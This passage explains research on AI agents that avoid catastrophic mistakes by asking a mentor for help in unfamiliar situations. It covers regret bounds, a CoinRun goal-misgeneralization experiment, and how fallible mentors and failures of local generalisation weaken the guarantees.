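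The example again has one number per situation and a million rounds, with $L = 1$. The familiarity threshold is now 0.001, and the learner makes about 32 mistakes. Each mistake changes the probabilities of what comes next by at most 0.001, so the total chance that the learner leaves the mentor's path is at most about 3.2 percent. Leaving it could lose up to 1 in every remaining round, so the regret is at most about 3.2 percent of a million, or 32,000. The loss from a trap still grows in proportion to the horizon, but the chance of falling into one shrinks fast enough to make up for it.

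In general, both the regret and the number of questions are at most of order $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$, again up to logarithms. For a million rounds this gives:

| Numbers that describe a situation | Threshold for familiarity | Questions, as a share of rounds | Regret per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 3 percent | 0.03 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 10 percent | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 32 percent | 0.32 |
| 10 | 0.28 | 53 percent | 0.53 |

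The shares fall as the horizon grows, but with ten numbers they fall extremely slowly, because the learner must ask at least once in every region of the space and the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use, and suggest that starting with a stock of recorded advice would help a lot.

Unlike Kosoy's agent, this learner does not aim to do better than its mentor, but it needs no list of possible environments and can handle an unlimited number of states.

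Simple versions of the idea work in experiments. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* tests it in CoinRun, a video game in which a trained program can learn a goal that matches the intended one during training but differs from it afterwards. The two goals fit the training evidence equally well, so more of the same training couldn't separate them. The program consistently did better when it could ask a supervisor for help in unfamiliar situations, under several methods of deciding when to ask.

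### A mentor who makes mistakes

All of these guarantees depend on how safe the mentor is. If the mentor has a 0.1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in each round, it has a 37 percent chance of getting through 1,000 rounds without one, and a learner with no regret does just as badly. Plaut and colleagues suggest that if no mentor is almost perfectly safe, it may be better not to take on the task.

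A mentor's isolated mistake can be worse than a steady weakness, because the learner may copy the mistake. Suppose the mentor gives good advice on every X-ray except one. The learner will apply the bad advice to similar X-rays, where the mentor would have been right. This violates the assumption of local generalisation, so the regret bound no longer applies. In Kosoy's algorithm, an action that the advisor might take counts as safe. If a careless advisor takes a fatal action once in a thousand rounds, the agent may treat that action as safe and take it the first time it looks best under a mistaken hypothesis.

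Asking twice doesn't help much here. In both algorithms, the mentor's choice takes effect immediately, so a wrong answer to the settlers' first question is final. If the shepherd is wrong with probability $e$, the settlers' regret is $eT$, which again grows in proportion to the horizon. They could ask several shepherds before setting out, but that helps only if the shepherds didn't all hear the same rumour.

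### When similar situations need different actions

Local generalisation fails if a tiny change in the situation makes the usual action fatal. Suppose one action is right everywhere except in a narrow band that covers 1 in 100,000 situations, where any mistake is fatal. In a million situations, about ten fall in the band. The learner can't recognise them, so if it asks for help in 1 percent of rounds, it has about a 99 percent chance of facing the first one without help. Plaut and colleagues prove that, without local generalisation, avoiding catastrophe can be impossible even for policy classes with a finite VC dimension.

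With local generalisation, a band that narrow can't be very dangerous, because the usual action is safe at its edges and every situation inside it is close to an edge. If situations lie on a line of length 1 and $L = 1$, the risk from a wrong action inside the band is at most 1 in 200,000.

Plaut and colleagues defend the assumption by pointing out that how similar two situations are depends on how they are described. If the risk of cancer jumps at exactly 3 mm, a good description would place spots of 3 and 3.1 mm far apart. The learner doesn't need the description itself, only a way to measure how far a new situation is from earlier ones. But that measure has to be right, and they consider building a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations a major open problem. A learner that mistakes a new situation for an old one won't ask for help when it most needs it.

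A mentor also has to have learned from something. The shepherd can help the settlers because somebody once went down into the valleys or saw them from another side. Otherwise, the settlers have only their prior and what they can see from the ridge. Plaut and colleagues hope that learners without a mentor could use experiences that were bad but not fatal, as someone who survives serious food poisoning becomes more careful about food. Their model doesn't yet include this, and it wouldn't help the settlers because it requires traps that give some warning, which the two valleys don't.
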